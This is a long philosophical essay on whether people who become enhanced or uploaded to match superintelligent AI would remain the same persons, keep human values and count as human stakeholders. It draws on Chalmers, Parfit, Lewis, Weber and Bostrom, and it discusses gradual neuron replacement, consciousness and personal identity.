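# Whether humans who reach parity with superintelligent AI still count as human stakeholders

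## What parity with superintelligent AI would ask of people

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than any person. Much of the debate about superintelligence is about whether people could control it, but another question is where people would fit in a world that contained it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists four options for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He is describing machines at least as far beyond the smartest human in intelligence as that human is beyond a mouse.

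Chalmers briefly dismisses extinction as obviously undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. Under isolation, people and machines would live apart, perhaps with one side in a virtual world of its own. He expects many people to dislike this because it would cut them off from progress made elsewhere. Under inferiority, everyone would share one world, but people would be the lesser party. He doubts that this could work, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster, and he thinks it threatens to make human lives much less significant. He grants that it may look better if the machines value human happiness above all else, but he would still much rather be their peer. The remaining option is integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

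Most of this is preference, and it gives a reader who would be content in a quiet enclave no reason to change their mind. Many people already live among others who are much more capable than they are and do not find their lives pointless. The remark about speed is harder to dismiss, because it bears on whether a slower party could protect its interests in any dealings with a faster one.

Parity, the aim of integration, means having roughly the speed, capacity and bargaining power of the most capable AI systems. Those systems keep improving, so the standard keeps rising, and Chalmers argues that machines that design better machines could push both speed and intelligence towards the limits of physics. The standard would stop rising only at technological maturity, when a civilisation has developed nearly every capability physics allows, and by then it would be far beyond anything a brain can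 do.

### Why the biological brain is the obstacle

Chalmers writes that to match nonbiological systems in the long run, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, reprints a fuller account of the physics than Chalmers gives, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a processor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times as fast. He adds that nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange them at the speed of light.

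The figure for neurons is somewhat low. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, took slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients and stimulated the fastest-firing type of cell to its maximum rate. The human cells averaged a maximum of 338 Hz, and the fastest reached about 640 Hz. Using the average reduces the gap from a factor of ten million to about six million, which is still far too large for people to close.

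Size is the other constraint. The skull of *Homo sapiens* holds some 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. A bigger skull would bring only limited gains. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that wiring would cause problems long before heat and blood supply, which would probably not stop a brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. If every unit in a network connects directly to every other, U units need U(U − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Real brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only a small share of the rest, but as they grow, wiring still takes up a larger share of their volume and signals take longer to cross. In Hofman's model, which extrapolates from other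 primates, the regions beneath the cortex start to shrink once the whole brain passes about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and very large brains may integrate information less well despite having more neurons. An engineer could depart from the primate layout, but signals would still travel along slow nerve fibres.

A faster link between brain and computer would not be enough by itself either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people type, move, perceive and remember at about 10 bits a second. This rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. In typing, it depends on which keys a person strikes, not how hard. More electrodes might carry far more signal out of the head without making the brain form choices much faster.

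These figures compare the speed of components rather than the speed of thought, and the brain makes up for slow components by running a great many at once. Bostrom's narrower point is that whatever a brain does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred sequential steps, so machines will always have the advantage in work that must be done in order. This gives Chalmers good support on speed and fair support on capacity, but it has little bearing on bargaining power. A slow party with secure legal rights, or with a fast and loyal agent, might bargain perfectly well, depending on institutions and the machines' values.

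### The dilemma

Suppose, though, that Chalmers is right about what parity requires. People who stay much as they are will not reach it, and people who change enough to reach it may no longer be the same people. The bad outcome of changing that much is replacement, where humans' place is taken by beings who are not the original people and do not have their values.

How serious this is depends on what has to change, and parity requires several different changes. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, so running a mind faster does not in itself make it more intelligent. Moving a mind onto faster hardware could therefore change its material and speed but leave its organisation intact. He argues that a person could survive a change of this kind, in which their neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts that do exactly the same job.

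Bostrom notes that human working memory holds four or five items, and he imagines digital minds with far more room, built-in faculties for engineering or business strategy, and memories that they swap like files. A person who acquired all of these would think differently, whatever their mind was made of. Parity in bargaining power could require an even stranger change, because a digital agent can copy itself until it fills the available hardware, and the copies can share a single goal. A person who wanted to keep up by the same means would have to become many copies too.

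An argument about faithful replacement parts does not cover these changes, and Chalmers does not claim that it does. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he considers a mind rebuilt on a wholly different architecture. He judges it reasonable to say that the person survives, provided the rebuilding proceeds one component at a time and each stage keeps reasonable psychological continuity with the last.

Some people would not see replacement as a loss. Chalmers distinguishes how good an outcome is for oneself and those one cares about from how good it is from a neutral standpoint. He says that replacing humans wholesale with nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad in the first sense, but that there is a case for calling it good in the second, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He leaves the matter open. Someone who judges only from the neutral standpoint can accept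 the dilemma without distress, but it troubles those who wanted parity for the sake of people now alive, or so that humans would keep a say in how the world is run.

### Three tests

Any proposed route to parity therefore has to be judged on whether the resulting being is the same person who started, whether it has the same values, and whether it has a claim to be treated as a human stakeholder. A human stakeholder here is a party whose interests or say count in an arrangement with AI because it is human or continues someone who was.

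"Same person" can refer to two kinds of identity. Two things are qualitatively identical when they share all their qualities, as two new coins might, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If Chalmers were killed, he would be dead even if the twin lived on. Philosophers disagree about what makes a later person numerically identical to an earlier one. Biological theories require the brain or the organism to survive, while psychological theories require the right continuity of memory and other mental states. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one, with many of the rest undecided. No verdict on the person test will therefore satisfy everybody, and it matters which theory an argument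 assumes.

Psychological theories of personal identity rely on two relations that are easily confused. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of ninety may remember being fifty, and at fifty may have remembered being fifteen, yet at ninety have none of the memories, plans or temper she had at fifteen. She is psychologically continuous with the girl she was but hardly connected to her. An ordinary lifespan limits how far the two relations diverge, but a much longer or much more heavily altered life might not.

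The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about identity. Chalmers describes Parfit's case of a brain whose two hemispheres are put into separate bodies, where each functions well and keeps many of the original person's properties. The original person cannot be identical to both, because the two are not identical to each other, yet it seems wrong to call the operation a death. Parfit suggested that the original stands in a special relation to each of them, made up of the psychological links just described, and that this relation is what matters in survival, with or without identity. If he was right, failing the test of strict identity may not be a disaster, and it becomes possible for someone to survive "to some extent".

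The three tests can give different answers about a single case. Take another of Chalmers's examples, in which a machine scans Dave's brain and runs a copy on a computer while leaving the brain unharmed. There are now two of them, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the machine, and at the start they share every memory and every value. Chalmers finds it natural to say that Dave is BioDave, and that DigiDave, though he presumably has some rights, has no claim on Dave's possessions or friends. On that view DigiDave passes the test of values and fails the test of personhood. (A follower of Parfit could say that Dave survives as both, which, as Chalmers concedes, makes the question of who has which rights uncomfortable.)

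In an extension of Chalmers's story, BioDave accepts forty years of upgrades, each a small step from the last, and ends up caring only about proving theorems. By continuity he is still Dave, but Dave's old values survive only in the copy, DigiDave. If a settlement with the machines had reserved a seat for Dave, the person test would give it to BioDave and the values test would give it to DigiDave. Neither test would establish that the occupant holds the seat as a human. A rule that required a human body would admit BioDave for as long as the upgrades left him one. A rule that required only descent from a human would admit them both, giving Dave two votes.

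### Whether changed people would keep human values

Chalmers thinks human-based AI is likely to have the same basic values as the people it came from, and so could lead to a world that broadly conforms to human values. Human-based AI, unlike AI that people design from scratch, consists of enhanced humans or emulations, which are running computer models of particular people's brains. These systems would probably inherit human failings too, but people understand those failings well. Chalmers prefers human-based AI partly because he expects it to keep human values, and that expectation has to be tested against concrete cases of enhancement and uploading.

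This expectation concerns beings that did not exist when Chalmers wrote, and he qualifies it by saying that less basic values may shift with circumstances. For example, both groups would share the basic value of self-preservation, but it might lead emulations to value emulations more than people who are not emulated would. He counts this as a difference in nonbasic values only, but it matters more when standing is at issue. An emulation could keep all its original basic values and still disagree with unmodified humans about how much emulations' interests should count, which would make it a doubtful spokesman for those humans wherever the two groups' interests conflicted. Chalmers adds that the differences would grow if designers made many emulations of one person or adjusted an emulation's values after setting it up.

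Chalmers also does not guarantee that values which survive the first step will last all the way to superintelligence, whether or not the process starts with humans. Each generation may want to pass on its values and still fail, because an emergency forces it to build a powerful successor before it has got the values right, or because an enhancement has unforeseen effects. Even if the eventual system is merely neutral about something people value, rather than hostile to it, Chalmers expects that in the long run the world will not conform to that value. Competition among uploads could add to the pressure by rewarding those who give up what they used to care about, though he does not examine this possibility in this context.

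Greater intelligence might change what a mind values. On the view that Chalmers associates with David Hume, a being can want anything, however rational it is, so becoming more intelligent gives it no reason to drop its old aims. On the view he associates with Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject its predecessors' values as mistakes. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. If Kant's view is closer to the truth, an enhanced person could fail the test of having the same values because they had come to hold better ones. The people who began the enhancement would then have to decide whether that was the future they had wanted for themselves.

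## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers's claim that a person could survive the gradual replacement of their neurons rests on an older thought experiment. The roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), imagined a surgeon who empties a patient's skull a little at a time while the patient stays conscious. At each step, a computer simulates a small group of neurons and then overrides their output, while the rest of the brain exchanges signals with the simulation. Moravec told the imagined patient that "you should experience no difference" (quoted in *The New Atlantis*). In his scenario, the patient's skull ends up empty and their mind runs on a machine, without any break in their train of thought.

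Chalmers describes a version that needs no surgeon, called nanotransfer. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, perhaps leaving the cell's receivers and transmitters in place and sending the processing to a computer by radio. It then moves from neuron to neuron until it has replaced them all. Chalmers calls the finished system a functional isomorph of the brain, meaning that each part responds to its inputs as the old part did and the parts connect in the same pattern.

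He asks whether this system would be conscious and whether it would be the original person. The question of consciousness comes first because an upload without experiences would at best be a zombie version of that person.

### Whether consciousness would survive

As the neurons go, consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade out, or stay.

If consciousness vanishes suddenly during the process, replacing one component must take the person from full consciousness to none. Chalmers divides that component into ten or more pieces and replaces them one at a time. Consciousness then either fades across the pieces or vanishes at one of them, in which case he divides that piece too. Anyone who maintains that consciousness disappears suddenly must eventually say that replacing a single neuron, or a fragment of one, eliminates it, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely.

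If consciousness faded gradually instead, a person partway through the replacement might see only in black and white, or still see but no longer hear. Because all the parts would work as before, this person would behave as before, describe colours just as vividly and plausibly believe the description. They would be conscious but badly wrong about their own consciousness. Chalmers finds this hard to take seriously and concludes that full consciousness most likely remains throughout.

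That leaves open whether the experiences stay the same, since red might gradually come to look blue. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), an earlier paper, Chalmers defends the stronger principle that a functional isomorph has exactly the same kinds of experience as the original. He imagines a silicon circuit installed beside the neural one it duplicates, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change how colours looked to the person each time, and the person would never notice.

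Both arguments rely on the authority of people's beliefs and reports about their own minds, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected to this. Richard Brown's *The Singularity, Again* describes a seminar at which Prinz said that Chalmers begs the question against anyone who thinks biology matters to consciousness. The upload is stipulated to behave just like the original, so it would say it is conscious either way, and Prinz concluded that nobody could ever know whether it is. Chalmers answered that people should take such reports, and the judgments behind them, at face value unless they have a specific reason for doubt.

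Brown proposed a trial in which a person uploads, examines their experience carefully, then returns to their biological brain and says what they remember. Prinz did not think this would be enough, because the system would have changed so drastically in between. He compared the case to Daniel Dennett's view that people have no experiences in dreams and only wake up believing they did.

Prinz is right about the testimony. A conscious upload and an unconscious one would say the same words, so their words can't show which is conscious. Chalmers can reply that his argument also relies on how strange it would be for a rational, partly conscious person to be so mistaken about their own experience. But someone who thinks that silicon contributes no experience already expects that mistake, because they think the processes that produce beliefs about experience would continue after the experience had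 gone. Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the audience problem, since the people the argument needs to persuade are the ones with reason to distrust the half-replaced patient. He argues in *AI and Consciousness* that nobody yet knows whether experience requires biological processes that silicon could never replicate.

Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) offers a way to resist the argument without distrusting the patient. He calls it perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material. He argues that it fails if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious neural activity has a certain kind of structure. Both assumptions are open to dispute, so he has shown how a critic could consistently resist Chalmers, but not that uploads would lack experience.

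Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He may well be right, but they would be just as convincing if they were not conscious. If a settlement with AI counted such uploads as human stakeholders, they would argue for their interests exactly as the original people would have. But if Prinz's worry were correct, there might be no one there with interests to protect.

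### Whether anyone could build the parts

The argument so far has assumed that the replacement parts work. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci rejects the premise behind this assumption, that a mind is something a computer can run. Pigliucci (2013) objects that defenders of this computational theory of mind treat the Church–Turing thesis as a mathematical proof of their view. The thesis is, roughly, that an idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Pigliucci is right on this narrow point, because the thesis leaves open whether having an experience consists in carrying out a procedure.

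Pigliucci's better-known objection is an analogy with photosynthesis. Scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate it, but no simulation will ever produce sugar. The blog post *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes the analogy and rejects it. Chalmers, though not answering Pigliucci, notes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a thing's parts are organised. He thinks the same is true of being conscious, because of the fading argument. The photosynthesis analogy gives no reason to think consciousness is like sugar instead, so Pigliucci needs a separate argument for that.

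The analogy also fits neuron replacement less well than it fits a brain scan running on a distant server. To replace a neuron, a device has to deliver real signals to the cells around it, just as an artificial leaf would have to deliver real sugar to the tree. Chalmers accepts that the whole project could fail if some of what a neuron does is not computable, because no program could then duplicate it.

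John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out another of Pigliucci's complaints in steps: a conscious upload is possible only if people know how to create a functional isomorph of a brain; they do not know this; so a conscious upload is not possible. As stated, the argument would also wrongly show that telephones were impossible in 1800, because nobody then knew how to build one. The complaint does count against anyone who makes plans that depend on uploading.

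Wang Huaping's *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* goes further, arguing that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in one particular physical system. This would make it a kind of "mortal" computation, which cannot outlive the hardware that performs it. On this view, neither copying the brain's structure nor migrating it elsewhere would transfer consciousness. Survival as an unconscious upload would be pointless, and a conscious upload would have its own consciousness rather than the original person's. If Wang is right about the dissipative processes, gradual replacement fails along with every other kind. But a living brain also renews its matter while the person survives, so a defender of gradual replacement will ask why a slow change to silicon must end the person's consciousness when that renewal does not.

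The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised the more practical difficulty that neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers agrees that a simulation would need to include the biochemistry that lets them adapt, but he calls this extra detail a difference in degree. He also says that an upload only has to match the brain's functioning to within something like the background noise of ordinary life. His "seat-of-the-pants" estimate is that researchers will be able to simulate individual cells, with their connections and adaptability, by the end of this century. He allows another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

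So far, researchers have emulated small brains using simplified neurons. Biologists mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in the 1980s. In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from that wiring the same year. Experiments on flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about feeding, although it gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, together with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Nanotransfer requires learning everything that one particular living neuron does and then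 taking over from it, which none of these projects attempted.

### Whether the same person would survive

Even if the replacement parts work and consciousness continues, it is a further question whether the result is the same person. Chalmers has a separate argument that it would be. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. Daveₙ is the system after *n* months, so Dave₁₀₀ has no biological brain left.

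1. At every stage before the hundredth, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If every stage is the same person as the one before it, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

Premise 2 only applies the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies premise 1 has to say that, at some step, replacing 1 per cent of the brain ends a life. Chalmers can repeat the experiment with smaller and smaller portions until the critic has to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. On that view, because neurons die every day, people might be dying all the time without knowing it.

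This argument has the form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave survives almost completely as Dave₁, less as Dave₅₀ and perhaps not at all as Dave₁₀₀. Chalmers asks why anyone should call this a slow death rather than a continuing life, given that ordinary brains replace their matter too. This reply is good as long as only the matter changes. Dave₅₀ remembers, wants and believes just what Dave would have, so it is hard to say which part of him has faded.

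To make the best case for survival, Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. Replacing one or a few neurons at a time would not interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream would run through the whole procedure, and Chalmers argues that a single stream means a single person. This argument relies on the earlier conclusion that consciousness is preserved, so Prinz's doubt applies here too. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers calls continuity of consciousness the best guide to survival but does not claim that it is infallible. He cannot rule out that one stream might belong to one subject at its start and another at its end.

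He then speeds the procedure up from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he would not survive an instant replacement of his whole brain. Someone who thinks instant uploading is death can use the same comparison to argue that gradual uploading is death too. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider reason in this direction, holding that gradual uploading that destroys the brain faces exactly the same problems as instant uploading and that there is good reason to be pessimistic about both.

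One problem is location. Dave might be in a biological body in Australia at one moment and in a computer in the United States the next, without passing through anywhere in between, and Corabi and Schneider deny that objects behave like this. Chalmers answers that some do. Yale University moved to New Haven in the eighteenth century, and we can easily imagine a decree moving it instantly. Electronic databases can also jump this way. This answer will not be decisive for someone who thinks a person is much more like a tree than a university. Corabi and Schneider cannot reply that people, unlike universities, are basic ingredients of the world, because they intend their argument to hold for materialists, who think people are made of smaller things.

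Critics say that gradual uploading also involves a jump, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the upload begins to exist. Chalmers thinks they have the wrong procedure in mind. In nanotransfer, the system keeps working throughout as it goes from 100 per cent biological to 99 per cent biological and 1 per cent silicon, and so on. If the person moves at all, the move happens one neuron at a time. Chalmers is right about nanotransfer, but the objection would still apply to a machine that recorded the neurons one by one and switched on a finished model only at the end. Anyone considering gradual uploading would therefore need to know which procedure was being offered.

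Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, it could preserve it in two places at once. Chalmers doubts this, because the new parts have to work with what remains of the old brain. A spare copy that has no effect on the brain is not part of the system. If two copies both drive the brain, they are best thought of as parts of one system. If engineers divided the result into two independent minds, he would treat it like the case of the separated hemispheres, which is a problem for every theory of identity, with or without uploading.

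The philosopher Clas Weber thinks both camps are wrong to treat all uploading alike. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, he argues that a person could survive gradual replacement, but not instant replacement or a procedure that scans the brain and builds a copy. He is answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who hold that the rate of replacement cannot matter. Replacing a thousand neurons a second would take about a thousand days, and they ask at what point between that rate and an instant swap a slight increase in speed could become fatal.

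Weber points out that the rate of replacement seems to matter for ordinary things. A car whose owner replaces worn parts over twenty years is still the same car, but if a mechanic throws out every part and assembles the same model from new ones, the result is a different car. He explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later states. A new part is foreign at first and becomes one of the old parts by working alongside them for a while.

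He gives a toy model of an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If a mechanic replaces one part per unit of time, then after ten units 97 of the 100 parts producing the next state are old. At five parts per unit the number is 85, and at ten it is 70. At a rate of *r* parts per unit, the share of old parts is 100 − 3*r* per cent, which reaches zero once the rate passes about 33. At that rate the mechanic replaces the entire object before any new part becomes old.

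Slow uploading, then, turns a single brain from biological into silicon, whereas an instant swap destroys one brain and installs another. Weber adds the widely held view that people survive as long as their brain exists and can support their mental life, so Dave survives only the slow procedure.

This gives Chalmers's pessimist a principled reason to stop short of instant uploading, and it explains why Chalmers himself calls gradual uploading the safest kind. But it does not specify how slow the replacement must be. The three units in the model are arbitrary, and Weber has no figure for how long a silicon neuron would need to become part of a brain, so his approval of a procedure lasting several weeks may not extend to one lasting an hour. He accepts that in some borderline cases it may be indeterminate whether the person survives. He also assumes that the half-silicon brain still supports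 a mental life, though he acknowledges that biological theorists of the mind would disagree.

### What a perfect replacement leaves unchanged

Suppose Chalmers and Weber are right that Dave₁₀₀ is Dave. He also has Dave's values, because his new parts do what the old ones did, so he wants and chooses what he would have without the replacement. Whether he could hold a human seat would still depend on the rule for filling it, as it did with BioDave and DigiDave.

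He is also no more capable than Dave was. His working memory is as small as Dave's, and he makes choices no faster. Chalmers allows the new parts to differ from the old ones only within ordinary background noise, which leaves no room for improvement. Silicon's speed doesn't help him during the procedure either, because a part that fired a thousand times too fast would not do the old part's job among the remaining neurons.

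After the last neuron had been replaced, an engineer could speed up all the parts together. The parts would keep the same relations to one another, so a functionalist, who thinks that only causal organisation matters, has little reason to think Dave would be lost. The world would seem to slow down around him. Chalmers thinks speed could matter a great deal. He imagines a being that could do in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years, and he places it many levels above any human, but the example relies on hundreds of geniuses as well as speed. Dave at a million times his old pace would have far more time to think, but he would still think the way he did before.

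To match the most capable AI systems in anything but speed, Dave needs parts that do more than his old ones did, and such parts remove the main support for both of Chalmers's arguments. The argument against fading experience relied on Dave's behaviour staying the same, so that any loss of experience would have to go unnoticed. An enhanced Dave behaves differently, and he might well notice that his experience had changed and say so. The argument for identity relied on each new 1 per cent doing the work of the 1 per cent it replaced. If a surgeon installs parts that alter how Dave reasons or what he cares about, premise 1 may still be true at every stage, but it needs a defence for such changes, and the everyday turnover of matter in the brain is no longer a fair comparison.

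## One person enhanced step by step over centuries

Replacing Dave's parts with more capable ones could change him only a little at a time. Surgeons might enlarge his working memory one year, add a mental faculty for engineering ten years later, and continue for centuries. He would still recognize himself after each operation, yet by the end he might have almost nothing in common with the man who agreed to the first one.

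### Methuselah

The philosopher David Lewis described a similarly gradual change, though without any surgery, in *Survival and Identity* (1976). He took the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969, and supposed that new memories gradually crowd out old ones. At 150, Methuselah remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and at 200 hardly anything from before he was 70. The character he had at 90 has almost vanished by 220, and he learns that it is futile to set himself distant goals. *Identity and Personal Identity* describes Methuselah at 900 as remembering nothing he did at 24 and having none of the ambitions, interests or character traits he had then.

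Lewis thought a theory of personal identity should make it literally true that Methuselah becomes a different person after about a century and a half. His own theory, which he defended again in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), treats a life as a series of short stages. A person is the largest collection of stages that all have strong enough mental links to one another. Methuselah at 24 and Methuselah at 900 have no such links, so no single person includes them both.

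No exact date separates one person from the next, however. Suppose that strong links last 137 years, an arbitrary figure that Lewis uses. Methuselah's stage at age 300 then belongs to the same person as his stage at 200, and also to the same person as his stage at 400, but the stages at 200 and 400 do not belong to the same person. The stage at 300 must therefore be part of more than one person's life. Since a stretch of 137 years can begin at any moment, that stage is part of infinitely many lives. To avoid saying that many people are present at once, Lewis counts people who share their present stage as one for the time being.

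*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that this way of counting still leaves the theory in conflict with common sense, and that the theory leads to further absurdities. One difficulty concerns Methuselah's hope to go on living. In his postscripts, Lewis discusses a similar hope in a case where two people share their early stages and later divide. The shared stage does the thinking for both, so it cannot hope that one in particular survives. It can hope that at least one does, or that both do, and Lewis thinks that satisfying the weaker hope is enough for what ordinarily matters in survival. If the same goes for Methuselah at 300, his weaker hope comes true as long as any of the overlapping people carries on, even though others are coming to an end all the time, which is far from what most people mean when they say they want to live.

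A simpler way to agree with Lewis's verdict is to say that the boundary is vague. *Identity and Personal Identity* sets out 899 statements, running from "Methuselah at 1 is Methuselah at 2" to "Methuselah at 899 is Methuselah at 900". If Methuselah at 900 is a different person from Methuselah at 1, the statements cannot all be true. Yet none is definitely false, so at least one must be neither definitely true nor definitely false. The book compares this to a carpenter turning a table into a chair through tiny changes. No single change seems to destroy the table, but it is very plausible that no one piece of furniture existed throughout.

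Chalmers had a good answer to this kind of reasoning when a surgeon was only replacing neurons with exact equivalents, because nobody could say which part of Dave had faded. But Methuselah has identifiably lost his memories, his plans and his temper.

Even so, it doesn't follow that Methuselah has died. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit points out that calling someone "a different person" can simply mean that his qualities have changed. Parfit thinks that becoming numerically someone else requires a break in psychological continuity, not just a loss of direct connections, and Methuselah's continuity is never broken.

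### What a chain of small upgrades preserves

Whether a chain of continuity is unbroken depends on how strong each link has to be. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) requires every link to be a strong connection. A person is strongly connected from one day to the next if the number of direct connections is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.

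These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that each of Dave's upgrades keeps 98 per cent of the direct links to any earlier stage, and that strong connectedness requires at least half of those links. After ten upgrades, about 82 per cent of his links to the original Dave remain. After 34 upgrades, 50.3 per cent remain. The next upgrade lowers this to 49.3 per cent, so Dave is no longer strongly connected to the man who started. About 13 per cent remain after 100 upgrades, and about 1 per cent after 228.

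Every neighbouring pair of stages still shares 98 per cent, because Dave keeps forming new memories and intentions that the next upgrade mostly leaves alone. Continuity is a chain of these links, so it holds however long the series runs. Strong connectedness can fail over the same series. The original Dave is strongly connected to Dave after 34 upgrades, who is strongly connected to Dave after 35, but the original is not strongly connected to Dave after 35. Strong connectedness therefore cannot be what makes someone the same person, because if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.

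The time between upgrades doesn't affect the result. Dave falls below half after 35 upgrades, which takes 350 years at one a decade and just under three years at one a month. The figure may also fall below half over an ordinary long life, as it probably does for the woman of ninety who has forgotten being fifteen, so falling below half is not a sign of death. Dave's case is different because nothing stops his figure from continuing to fall towards zero.

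Parfit's psychological spectrum, adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams, makes it easier to see how much depends on continuity. It is a range of possible operations on one man, each done in a single session. In the first, a surgeon replaces a few of the man's memories with ones that fit the life of Napoleon. Each later operation replaces slightly more memories and traits, until in the last the man wakes with all of Napoleon's character and none of his own. His brain and body continue throughout. Williams argued that the man survives even the last operation, since the small difference between neighbouring operations could not determine whether he lives or dies. Parfit replied that in the middle of the range, the question of whether the man survives may have no answer, because someone who knew exactly which memories and traits would remain would already know everything there was to know.

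Suppose the surgeon reaches the far end slowly, with a handful of changes each year. Every stage is strongly connected to the one before, so the man is psychologically continuous with the Napoleonic character he becomes. Anyone who thinks continuity is enough for identity has to say that he survives the slow version. If they also think continuity is required, they have to say that he does not survive the overnight one. Yet the two men at the end could be exactly alike, in which case the slow version leaves no more of the original man than the overnight one does.

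On the standard psychological theory, then, being the same person requires only continuity. According to the 2001 article, that theory doesn't require connectedness for identity or for what matters in survival, and Lewis is unusual in requiring it for both. Parfit thinks identity requires only continuity, but that what matters in survival includes connectedness and so comes in degrees. On his view, Dave after a hundred upgrades would still be Dave, and would keep Dave's house and debts. But the original Dave, deciding whether to have the first upgrade, would have reason to ask how much of what he loves and hopes for would survive.

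Parfit concludes from this that people are not irrational if they care less about their distant future because they expect fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals to survive into it. Most people, by contrast, care less about it simply because it is distant. If Parfit is right, a person who negotiated today for a share of the world in five hundred years might reasonably care rather little about the greatly altered self who would collect it. He adds in a note that such neglect could still be morally questionable, because it would leave later selves "disenfranchised". The later Dave has interests of his own, even if they are no longer the ones his earlier self set out to protect.

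All this assumes that upgrades wear away Dave's links evenly, and they might not. Suppose engineers could protect 40 per cent of his original links completely while the rest shrank by 2 per cent with each upgrade. After a hundred upgrades he would keep about 48 per cent instead of 13. If they protected half, he would never fall below the cut-off. A natural way to defend centuries of enhancement is therefore to specify what must stay fixed.

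### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, imagines one person being enhanced gradually. He calls a being posthuman if its health, intellect or emotional life greatly exceeds anything a current human could attain without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He leaves aside whether this is feasible and how it would affect society.

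He illustrates the change with a story addressed to the reader. At first your memory improves, you concentrate more easily and you hear more in music. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play in a jazz band and work on your first novel. By your 170th birthday you are inventing art forms and speaking a language descended from English that lets people share thoughts no unaugmented human could have. You also work to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and you are always ready to help people struck by misfortune.

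Bostrom accepts that a good life doesn't benefit someone who won't be there to live it. A man called Joe Bloggs might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life, but if Bloggs had to lose all his own memories and goals to become Haydn, he might not survive the change. Bostrom says it is not at all clear that Bloggs would survive even if the change were gradual. He is more cautious than a theorist who relies on continuity alone, who would say that Bloggs survives if the change is gradual enough.

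Becoming posthuman is different, in his view, because a person could keep her memories, goals and skills, and much of her personality. He thinks that the case for her survival is strongest under seven conditions:

1. The changes add new capacities or improve old ones, without sacrificing any she already has.
2. They happen gradually, over an extended period.
3. She chooses each step freely and competently.
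4. The new capacities do not stop her from using the old ones from time to time.
5. She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
6. She keeps many of her old relationships and social connections.
7. The transformation fits her life story and her idea of herself.

A transformation that met all seven conditions would be very different from the Napoleon switchboard case. Bostrom does not think every condition is strictly necessary, and he warns against holding technological change to a stricter standard than migration, a change of career or a religious conversion.

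Much depends on whether the conditions apply to each upgrade or to the whole series. Dave could keep nearly all of his memories and desires at each of a hundred upgrades, meeting the fifth condition every time, and still end up with only 13 per cent of the original ones. Preventing this would require comparing each new version with the original rather than with the previous version. Bostrom does not say which reading he intends. The stricter reading gives better protection, but it also limits how much a person can change over the whole series. Someone who must always keep many of her original desires can gain a great deal of ability but has limited freedom to change what she uses it for.

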